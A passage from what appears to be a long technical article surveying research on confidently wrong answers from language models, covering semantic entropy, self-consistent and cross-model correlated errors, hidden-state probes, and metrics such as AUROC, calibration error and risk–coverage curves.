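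Two of these six examples also look like faults in the answer key. In one, the question is what to call the measure of the number of different species in an area. The key has "biodiversity", and the model answered "species richness", the standard term in ecology. In the other, the question is who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The key has June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and the model answered Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake. When Simhi and colleagues checked 40 random hallucinations by hand for *HACK*, only one was essentially correct, so such faults are rare among hallucinations in general. They may be more frequent among the most confident ones, since a model tends to be confident when there is a good reason for its answer.

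### Are the confident cases a group of their own?

Any imperfect certainty score will place some errors above its threshold. To show that more than chance was involved, Simhi and colleagues tested whether the same questions produced high-certainty hallucinations in both settings. They divided the number of questions in both sets by the number in either, and compared this overlap with that of 10,000 random, same-sized subsets of hallucinations. For base Mistral on TriviaQA, using the first token's probability, the overlap was 28 percent, compared with 5 percent for the random subsets. The difference was significant for every model and measure.

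A stricter comparison in the paper's appendix measures the same overlap for an equal number of the *least* certain hallucinations. For base Mistral, it was 23 percent, compared with 28 percent for the most certain ones. The most certain hallucinations overlapped by only 3 to 10 percentage points more than the least certain ones across the base models, and by 9 to 22 across the instruction-tuned models. In base models, most of the excess over random subsets therefore seems to arise because questions tend to produce similar levels of certainty in both settings. The instruction-tuned models provide better evidence that confident errors recur on particular questions.

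Simhi and colleagues also tried three methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low. One used the first token's probability, another estimated entropy from sampled answers, and the third counted the different answers among the samples. All three left a considerable share of the hallucinations in place, and the count of different answers did worst. Any method that withholds only uncertain answers must miss errors that its own measure rates as certain, so the more useful result is that changing the measure didn't solve the problem. The version published in November 2025 added a probe-based method, which did better on these errors than existing methods.

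*HACK* shows that average performance can hide this weakness. Methods based on certainty detected hallucinations well overall, but did much worse on those the model was certain about. Prompts asking the model to reflect on its answer did worst on these high-certainty hallucinations, while probes did about as well on them as on hallucinations overall. When Simhi and colleagues trained a probe with extra examples of high-certainty hallucinations, it improved on existing methods by 1 to 5 percentage points but still missed many errors.

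### Do the prompts create the errors?

The Alice-Bob prompt describes Bob as a weaker student who needs only half marks, then asks for his answer. Because a language model continues text, a wrong answer with high probability may be a good prediction of what Bob would say. If so, the experiment shows only that a model can play a role. This reading is less plausible for the Child setting, but it was also selected as a context where errors were expected.

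*HACK* answers much of the objection. Simhi and colleagues wrote 56 ordinary prompts, which human annotators rated as neutral. Some were requests for help modelled on real conversations, and one told the model to act as a knowledgeable assistant and rely on verifiable facts. With ten of these prompts, the three base models erred on 4 to 5 percent of the TriviaQA questions whose answers they knew, and on 7 to 11 percent of those in Natural Questions. With the Alice-Bob prompt, the rates were 4 to 6 percent and 9 to 14 percent, so its unusual framing accounts for only a small part of the errors. Across all 56 neutral prompts, 9 to 43 percent of the hallucinations were highly certain, much the same as before.

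The knowledge test still differed in format from the later prompts. It included three worked examples and they included one, which may have changed some answers. But the test does seem to pick up a real difference between known and unknown questions. Adding a fixed vector to the model's activations supplies no new facts, yet with the neutral prompts it corrected 16 to 21 percent of the errors on known questions, compared with only 5 to 6 percent of those on unknown ones.

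These percentages describe a small part of all a model's errors. Base Mistral got about 5 percent of its known TriviaQA answers wrong with neutral prompts, and about 18 percent of those errors were certain by the first token's probability, which is roughly 1 in 110 known questions. On Natural Questions the same calculation gives about 1 in 28. Mistral knew 15,493 TriviaQA answers, so a 5 percent error rate means about 770 errors. It failed all six attempts on another 7,650 questions, so about ten times as many errors come from questions whose answers it doesn't appear to know. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* leaves high-certainty errors on those questions to future work, so its 10 to 40 percent is not an estimate of how many wrong answers in general are confident.

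### How many wrong answers survive rephrasing

A broader count comes from Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA that Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-3-12B had answered wrongly, and asked each again in about ten paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. If any attempt gave the right answer, they labelled the error a *semantic illusion*. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, it was a *confabulation*. If none did but the model expressed doubt at least once, the label was *expressed uncertainty*. The shares of wrongly answered questions, in percent, were:

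| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62 | 36 | 2 |
| Same, plus one inviting "I don't know" | 64 | 4 | 32 |

Adding one instruction moved most of the persistent errors into the last column. Many of these errors evidently occurred because the model had no opportunity to decline. The labelling exaggerates the effect, though, because a single "I don't know" among many attempts is enough to change the label.

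The 62 percent figure also doesn't establish that most errors concern facts the model knows, because one right answer in any attempt counts as knowledge. For the median question with this label, Gemma answered only about 17 percent of 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama about 13 percent, and some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. Simhi and colleagues used a much stricter definition of a known answer, requiring six right answers out of six.

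"Confident" has a special meaning here too. For Kim and colleagues an answer is confident if its wording expresses no doubt, whatever its probability. Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed 34 percent of confabulations and 36 percent of semantic illusions under the answer-only instructions. With the extra instruction they missed 50 percent of the few confabulations that remained, though results varied widely between methods. It makes sense that these would be the hardest to detect, because the model had asserted them in every attempt even when invited to decline. (Errors that a model repeats across samples of the same prompt, known as self-consistent errors, are a related but separate category.)

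The labels also predicted which errors could be corrected. Under the answer-only instructions, the uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30 percent of the semantic illusions they detected and 4 percent of the confabulations. None of these methods had access to the paraphrases used to assign the labels.

### Why further training raises confidence

A base model learns to predict text, and its probabilities are often reasonably calibrated. Developers then turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example requests and answers (instruction tuning), and usually also by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a high reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarizes the evidence that both steps harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

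A small calculation shows why reinforcement learning can have this effect. Developers usually maximize the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting distribution p₀. The distribution that does this best is proportional to

p₀(answer) × exp(average reward for that answer / β)

Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3 on questions of a certain type, and nothing in its computation distinguishes the questions where B is right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Training with β = 0.1 then raises the odds of A over B from 2.3 to 127, so A's probability goes from 0.7 to 0.992. The entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.05 nats, but A is still wrong on 30 percent of these questions.

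Under the same assumptions, a starting probability of 0.6 becomes 0.92 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.99996. The order of the questions by confidence stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change and recalibration could restore the original values. But software that accepts any answer with confidence above 0.9 would accept all three, including the one with a 40 percent risk of error.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, the networks trained to score answers during reinforcement learning, often favour confident responses whether or not they are right. Most benchmarks also encourage guessing, because they score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes, following Kalai and colleagues (2025). A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then has an expected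 score of 0.1, while declining scores 0. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would score better on average than declining only when the guess had more than a 50 percent chance of being right.

### The measured effect of tuning

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues found that hallucinations had much higher probabilities in the instruction-tuned Mistral model than in the base model. On TriviaQA in the Child setting, about 20 percent of the base model's hallucinations had a probability of 0.5 or higher, while about 20 percent of the instruction-tuned model's had a probability of 0.9 or higher. Hallucinations also had higher probabilities in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma.

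A fixed threshold will therefore miss more errors after tuning. When a threshold is fitted separately to each model, the results are mixed. *HACK*, by Simhi and colleagues, reports results for base and tuned Mistral with fitted thresholds and neutral prompts. Judged by first-token probability, the share of hallucinations that counted as certain rose from 18 to 22 percent after tuning on TriviaQA questions, but fell from 40 to 29 percent on Natural Questions. Judged by semantic entropy, it rose on both datasets. So tuning clearly raised the probabilities of wrong answers, but it did not always make them harder to separate from right ones.

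*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares Pythia-7B with Dolly-v2-7B, an instruction-tuned version of the same model, on questions about cause and effect. After tuning, mean entropy fell from 1.32 to 0.92 nats, while expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.13 to 0.36. But random guessing on this test has an entropy of 1.39 nats, so the base model gave the answers nearly equal probability, and its good calibration was of little use for finding errors. The comparison shows that tuning produced unjustified confidence, but not that it destroyed a useful warning signal.

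Nobody can observe the true distribution q, so another test specifies a target distribution instead. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to sample from given distributions and measured the total variation distance between their choices and the targets. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A model that should say heads and tails equally often but says heads 90 percent of the time has a distance of 0.4.

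Averaged over five targets, instruction tuning increased the total variation distance by 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.26 for Mistral-7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models were imperfect too, and all of them failed on the targets with five options. Public descriptions of the Mistral model mention no reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning on examples may be enough to cause the distortion. Additional training on ordinary text was not the cause, since Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from the same Qwen base on trillions of extra non-instruction tokens, did about as well as that base. Total variation distance does not indicate whether a distribution has become sharper or just different, so these results are evidence of distortion but only indirect evidence of overconfidence.

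The models in all of these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 13 billion, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current models. Counting how often a model guesses instead of declining would not show whether they hold, because the count does not measure the probability the model gave each guess. An entropy threshold could have stopped a wrong guess with a probability of 0.3, but not one with a probability of 0.99. Two models that guess equally often could therefore differ greatly in how many of their errors MSP and entropy would catch.

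## Does sampling several answers reveal the errors that one distribution hides?

Sampling several answers can reveal an error if the answers differ, but not if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

There was good reason to expect sampling to help, because a next-token distribution covers only one step of an answer. A model may be nearly certain of each word in "The church opened in" and still be unsure of the year that follows. Entropy over whole answers includes uncertainty about the year, and semantic entropy retains this while excluding uncertainty about wording.

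### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over these three wordings is 0.94 nats, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Combining the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

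The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually about ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other in the context of the question. A separate language model makes this judgment.
3. Estimate the probability of each group and calculate the entropy over groups. The standard version uses the probabilities of the sampled answers, while the *discrete* version uses the share of samples in each group.

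Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the entailment test was right 93 percent of the time on trivia questions and 96 percent of the time on questions about a conversation.

Suppose we sample ten answers to the question of when the village church opened. Six give 1871, three give 1872 and one gives 1880. The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats. If all ten answers are worded differently, the entropy over exact wordings is ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the same as if they had given ten different years.

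The best-known test is in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). It covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five question sets, with ten samples per question. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a correctness probe on the final hidden state.

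Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to errors that change with the random seed, which they call confabulations. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes name the right protein mutation and sometimes a different one. (Kim and colleagues use the same word for almost the opposite, errors that persist through every paraphrase.) Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from false training data. Their test questions could produce both types, though, so the 0.790 is an average that includes errors the method was not meant to detect.

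### Asking the model to judge its own answer

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), another method that uses the same model. They give the model the question and a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model gives to the token for "true".

Farquhar and colleagues' version of P(True) also listed the sampled answers in the prompt and included up to 20 graded examples. Its average AUROC was 0.698. Unlike semantic entropy, P(True) can give a low score to an answer that appeared in every sample, because judging an answer is a different task from producing one. But a model that learned a falsehood from its training data may well judge it to be true.

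### When every sample agrees

If all ten answers give 1871 as the year the church opened, they form one group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, whether or not 1871 is correct. Semantic entropy depends only on the model's distribution over meanings, so, like token entropy, it can miss confidently wrong answers.

In some settings, models often give the same wrong answer in every sample. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that, in some datasets, models were wrong nearly half the time when all their sampled answers had the same meaning. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) also found that many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero. They combined semantic entropy with a correctness probe to help tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

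The problem is especially clear on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a mean semantic entropy over five samples of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Both are close to zero, and semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on hidden states.

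More samples mainly give a more precise estimate of the same distribution. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined runs in which the most common answer was wrong. They used other runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer to a question, then simulated independent draws at those frequencies. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the observed agreement on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and 59 to 78 percent on competition mathematics. For five open models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. Most agreement on a wrong answer therefore seems to come from a stable preference for that answer, and more samples can't show whether the preference is justified.

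A probe trained to predict semantic entropy has the same problem. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, wanted to avoid drawing ten samples for every question. They calculated semantic entropy for a set of training questions, labelled each value high or low, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from a single hidden state. Training the probe needs no information about which answers are right.

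The probes predicted the label with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95, in many cases before the model began its answer. On familiar question sets, they detected wrong answers about as well as correctness probes. On question sets outside the training data, their AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher than that of the correctness probes, though still below that of semantic entropy itself. But every unanimous wrong answer in the training data is labeled "low", so the better a probe learns its task, the more reliably it will rate such errors as safe.

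### Errors that survive fifteen samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's wrong answers stay the same across samples. They first had the model answer each question by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if all 16 answers entailed one another, and an *inconsistent error* otherwise. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, graded the answers, and a manual check of 300 grades found only one disagreement.

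The low temperature makes the samples much more likely to agree. Suppose a model gives one short answer a probability of 0.9 and an alternative 0.1. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples would be the first answer 21 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which raises the first answer's probability to 0.988, and all 15 samples would then be that answer 83 percent of the time. So the model doesn't always give a self-consistent error a probability near 1.

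To compare the two types fairly, Tan and colleagues built matched subsets. One had only self-consistent errors as its wrong answers, and the other had only inconsistent errors. Both had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. The authors used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ, which covers school science. The table gives AUROCs for one combination and the averages over all eight:

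| Method | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, inconsistent | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, self-consistent | Average, inconsistent | Average, self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

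Semantic entropy goes from one of the best methods to slightly worse than guessing, which follows almost directly from how the errors were selected. If 15 samples agree, the ten new samples used to compute semantic entropy will nearly always agree too, so almost every wrong answer in the subset scores about zero. Some right answers vary between samples and score higher. If all the wrong answers score zero and a share s of the right ones score above zero, the AUROC is (1 − s)/2, counting ties as half, so an s of just 8 percent gives 0.46.

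The other rows are more informative, because none of those methods compares samples. On self-consistent errors, mean log-probability falls nearly to chance, which fits the rest of the evidence on output scores. The probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear probes, fall less and remain useful. The only errors each probe saw in training were of the type it was tested on, so unfamiliarity with self-consistent errors can't explain the drop. A monitor in ordinary use would train on a mixture of errors and might do worse on self-consistent ones than the table suggests.

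### Stronger models and repeated errors

Tan and colleagues also counted errors across nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each, the larger model makes half as many errors, but the share that sampling can't detect rises from a quarter to a half.

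Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar pattern in commercial models, using 265,000 samples collected by participants in a graduate course. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of its 50 samples for 77 percent of the cases, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement for 62 percent of the cases and was wrong in 36 percent of those. In a smaller test, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached it for 88 percent of the questions and was wrong in 36 percent of those.

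Some of this agreement has causes other than a false belief about science. When Ding shuffled the answer options for 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer fell from 50 to 29 percent and GPT-4.1's from 46 to 39 percent. The models therefore partly favoured certain option letters. The answer key also appeared to be wrong for some questions.

Reasoning may be one cause of repeated errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with written reasoning on and off, changing nothing else. Each model answered every problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem were identical. If three of four wrong answers match, then three of the six possible pairs are identical, and the chance is 0.5.

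The chance was higher with reasoning in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on one set of math problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes got different problems wrong. But when Althoubi kept only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, the chance was still higher with reasoning in all nine combinations that had enough data.

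Reasoning still reduced errors overall. The average share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent, though the remaining errors were more alike. Althoubi also found that the relationship between answer log-probability and correctness can reverse. In one comparison with the 8-billion-parameter model, a high log-probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on.

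### Reading a second model

If a model repeats the same false answer and its own hidden states give only a weak warning, a different model may know better. Tan and colleagues gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, then trained another probe on the second model's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

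They chose λ on separate validation data. The second model processes the answer only once, so this takes much less compute than sampling. On Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87 when the probes were trained on the same question set, and from 0.73 to 0.83 when they were trained on the other one. Over all eight combinations, the average rose from 0.81 to 0.86 in the first case and from 0.75 to 0.83 in the second.

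The choice of second model affects what the gain means. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the first model's probe had an AUROC of 0.825 by itself:

| Second model | Second model's probe alone | Combined | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

With the 72-billion-parameter model, the best weight on the first model's probe was zero. Most of the gain from a large second model therefore probably comes from its greater knowledge, and someone who can run it might ask it the question instead. The small models are better evidence that two models contain different information. Each was a slightly worse judge than the first model, but combining it with the first model still improved results, by only 0.01 to 0.02.

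A second model can also help without access to hidden states. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's sampled answers with those of other models and used the average difference in meaning as the warning score. Two samples from each of five models worked better on average than ten samples from one. On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to guessing.

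### When two models make the same mistake

These methods work best when different models make different errors. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent.

Other measurements look much less encouraging. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. With four options, choosing randomly among the three wrong ones would produce 33 percent agreement. Errors were more alike among models that shared a developer or base architecture, and also among more accurate models.

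The figures of 9.6 and 60 percent can both be right because they have different denominators. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors, and a second model answers 70 of those questions correctly. On 18 of the other 30, or 60 percent, the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first, but it repeats that answer in every sample on only 10. The overlap by Tan and colleagues' definition is then 10 percent. Comparing the two models' answers would still miss all 18 errors on which they agree. That number depends on how often the second model is wrong and how often it gives the same wrong answer, so it could be much larger on harder questions.

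Small samples suggest that leading models from different companies share errors too. Ding found 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, where chance would give about 5. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, the count was 6 of 12, which was not clearly above chance.

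*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, but the correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

In the broadest recent comparison, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten benchmarks. They scored how often two models share wrong answers, where 0 is the rate expected from the two models' error rates and from how often the other 36 models choose each question's wrong answers, and 1 is the maximum. They also estimated how differently two models write by testing how much space a compression program saves when it compresses their texts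 together. The shared-error score averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote most differently.

Choosing a second model that writes differently may therefore help, but even those pairs shared more errors than expected. The measure also leaves out wrong answers that nearly all models give, because the baseline already includes them, and comparing the two models' answers would miss those errors. A probe on the second model's hidden states might still detect some of them, but Tan and colleagues' averages don't separate out the questions on which both models give the same false answer.

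## Which metrics show the gap, and which hide it?

Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy, which had looked like one of the best detectors, did no better than guessing when they scored it on self-consistent errors alone. Most evaluations instead give one figure for a whole test set, and that figure can be good even if the score is useless among confident predictions.

### One set of predictions, three metrics

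Suppose a model makes 200 predictions at four levels of MSP:

| MSP | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 48 | 2 | 96% |
| 0.94 | 48 | 2 | 96% |
| 0.60 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 0.30 | 15 | 35 | 30% |

The 141 right and 59 wrong predictions form 8,319 right-wrong pairs. MSP is higher for the right prediction in 7,084.5 of them, counting each tie as half, so its overall AUROC is 0.852.

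*Conditional AUROC* is AUROC computed only on predictions above a chosen confidence. Above 0.9 there are 96 right predictions and 4 wrong ones, which make 384 pairs. MSP orders half of these correctly, so its conditional AUROC is 0.50.

The overall AUROC hides this because those 384 pairs are less than 5 percent of the total. An internal signal that ranked all four confident errors as riskier than the 96 confident correct predictions would solve the problem completely, yet it would raise the overall AUROC only to 0.875.

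Calibration doesn't reveal the problem either. To calculate *expected calibration error* (ECE), one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

With ten bins of width 0.1, the first two rows of the table share a bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.96. Confidence equals accuracy in each of the other two rows, so the ECE is 0. Giving each row its own bin would raise the ECE to only 0.01.

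Conditional AUROC often depends on very few cases, because confident errors are rare. With 4 wrong predictions and 96 right ones, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard error of about 0.15, so it could easily come out at 0.3 or 0.7. Selecting predictions by their MSP also removes most of the variation in MSP, which puts it at a disadvantage against any signal that wasn't used in the selection. The comparison is still the right one for someone who already accepts every answer with an MSP above 0.9 and wants to know what else would help, but it doesn't show which score is better in general.

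### Risk and coverage

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its confidence meets a threshold. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the two standard quantities: *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered.

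In the table above, the risk is 4 percent at both 25 and 50 percent coverage, 16 percent at 75 percent, and 29.5 percent when the system answers every question. These figures show the problem because answering a quarter of the questions instead of half doesn't lower the risk, and a user who needs a risk of 2 percent can't get it at any threshold.

The area under this curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number:

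AURC = (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is the error rate among the i most confident predictions. Take the five predictions used earlier to explain AUROC, with right answers at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80 and wrong ones at 0.98 and 0.60. From most to least confident, they are right, wrong, right, right, wrong. The five risks are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average is 0.297.

Even a perfect ranking has a nonzero area under the risk-coverage curve, because at high coverage the system has to give its wrong answers too. With both errors ranked last, the risks are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.130. Subtracting this from the actual ranking's area gives 0.167, the *excess area* (E-AURC).

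Excess area penalizes confident errors more than AUROC does. If the two errors ranked third and fourth instead of second and fifth, the AUROC would still be 0.67, but the excess area would fall to 0.117. An error ranked first raises the risk at every coverage, while one ranked last raises it only when the system answers everything. With five predictions, an error ranked first adds about 11 times as much to the area under the risk-coverage curve as one ranked last.

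The excess area is still an average, so it can look good despite the floor at 4 percent. If ties are broken at random, the 200 predictions have an excess area of about 0.057, which would be among the better results in the experiments described below. The area also treats all errors as equally serious, so a wrong film date counts as much as a wrong drug dose. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical risk–coverage curves even if one makes its most serious errors with more confidence.

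Phillips and colleagues add a measure of whether a system meets the risk level that its operator asked for. *Target calibration error* (TCE) takes four steps:

1. Choose a target risk, such as 10 percent.
2. On a set of calibration questions, find the loosest threshold at which the error rate among answered questions is no higher than the target.
3. Apply that threshold to separate test questions and measure the risk there.
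4. Repeat for targets from 5 to 30 percent, and average the absolute difference between the measured risk and the target.

If the target risk is 10 percent and the measured risk is 18 percent, that target contributes 0.08 to TCE. A measured risk of 2 percent would also contribute 0.08, so TCE penalizes a system for being safer than requested.

### Semantic entropy against a correctness probe

Phillips and colleagues used these measures on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three question sets: TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and MedicalQA, which turns multiple-choice medical exam questions into open ones. They split each set of 1,000 questions into 700 for training, 150 for calibration and 150 for testing. They used a language model to judge whether each answer was right.

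They calculated semantic entropy from ten sampled answers. The correctness probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state just before the answer began, so it could give a warning before the model had written anything. A third score combined the two with another logistic regression. The AUROCs on TriviaQA were:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
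| Qwen3-4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The better signal depends on the model. The rank correlation between the two signals was only 0.34 to 0.54, so they partly detect different errors. With 150 test questions, though, each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.05, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

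The right and wrong answers with zero semantic entropy mentioned earlier came from Qwen on TriviaQA. The probe scored these answers across a wide range, and often scored the wrong ones as riskier.

A group of answers tied at zero entropy sets a minimum on the risk. Suppose 60 of the 150 test answers have zero entropy and 9 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers must accept all 60, because they have the same score, so the risk can't go below 15 percent. A probe can lower this minimum by giving the tied answers different scores.

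The risk floor is clearest for Ministral on BioASQ, where the entropy-based scores brought the risk down to 15 percent only when the model answered almost nothing. With a threshold tuned to a strict target, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above that target. Adding the probe lowered the floor and brought the measured risk closer to the target.

Using AUROC alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. For this model and question set, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791, but improved the excess area from 0.132 to 0.114 and TCE from 0.071 to 0.061. These changes are also within the noise, so they serve better as an illustration of how the metrics can disagree than as proof that the combination works.

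Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining the signals generally helps, but their full results support this much better for scores that take little compute than for semantic entropy. Adding the probe to the mean log-probability of the answer raised the AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Adding it to semantic entropy raised it in only 5. The excess area improved in 7 of the 12, and TCE in 5. For Qwen on TriviaQA, where the probe was strongest, TCE worsened from 0.045 to 0.077 even though AUROC and excess area both improved.

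The combination fails most clearly on MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17 to 23 percent of questions correctly. For Ministral, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.772 and the probe 0.569, and combining them gave 0.628. TCE rose from 0.196 to 0.532. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe is harder to calibrate when a model is seldom right. It may also have contributed that they used the same questions to train the probe and to set its weight, since a probe with thousands of inputs looks better on its training questions than on new ones. They acknowledge this problem but consider it mild.

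TCE becomes hard to interpret on such difficult questions. If a threshold rejects every question, there is no risk to measure, so Phillips and colleagues use the model's overall error rate instead. For Gemma on MedicalQA, six of the seven scores have a TCE of exactly 0.657. That is roughly Gemma's error rate of 0.83 minus the average target of 0.175, so those six systems probably declined every question at every target. TCE doesn't distinguish a system that never answers, which is useless but not unsafe, from one that answers everything regardless of the target.

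### Removing what confidence already explains

None of these metrics shows how much of a probe's success comes from information that was already in the output. A probe may predict errors well simply because it has learned to estimate MSP from the hidden state. The *confidence-controlled correlation* that Carmichael uses for next-token loss is designed to remove this part. The calculation goes as follows:

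1. Rank all tokens by their loss, and separately by probe score, by MSP and by the size of the hidden state.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the loss ranks from the MSP and size ranks, and subtract its predictions. What remains is the part of the loss ranking that confidence and size don't explain.
3. Do the same to the probe's ranks.
4. Correlate the two sets of remainders.

Using ranks keeps a few enormous losses from dominating the result. The following example has five tokens and two probes, with MSP as the only control. "Doubt" ranks the tokens from highest MSP to lowest.

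| Token | Doubt | Loss | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

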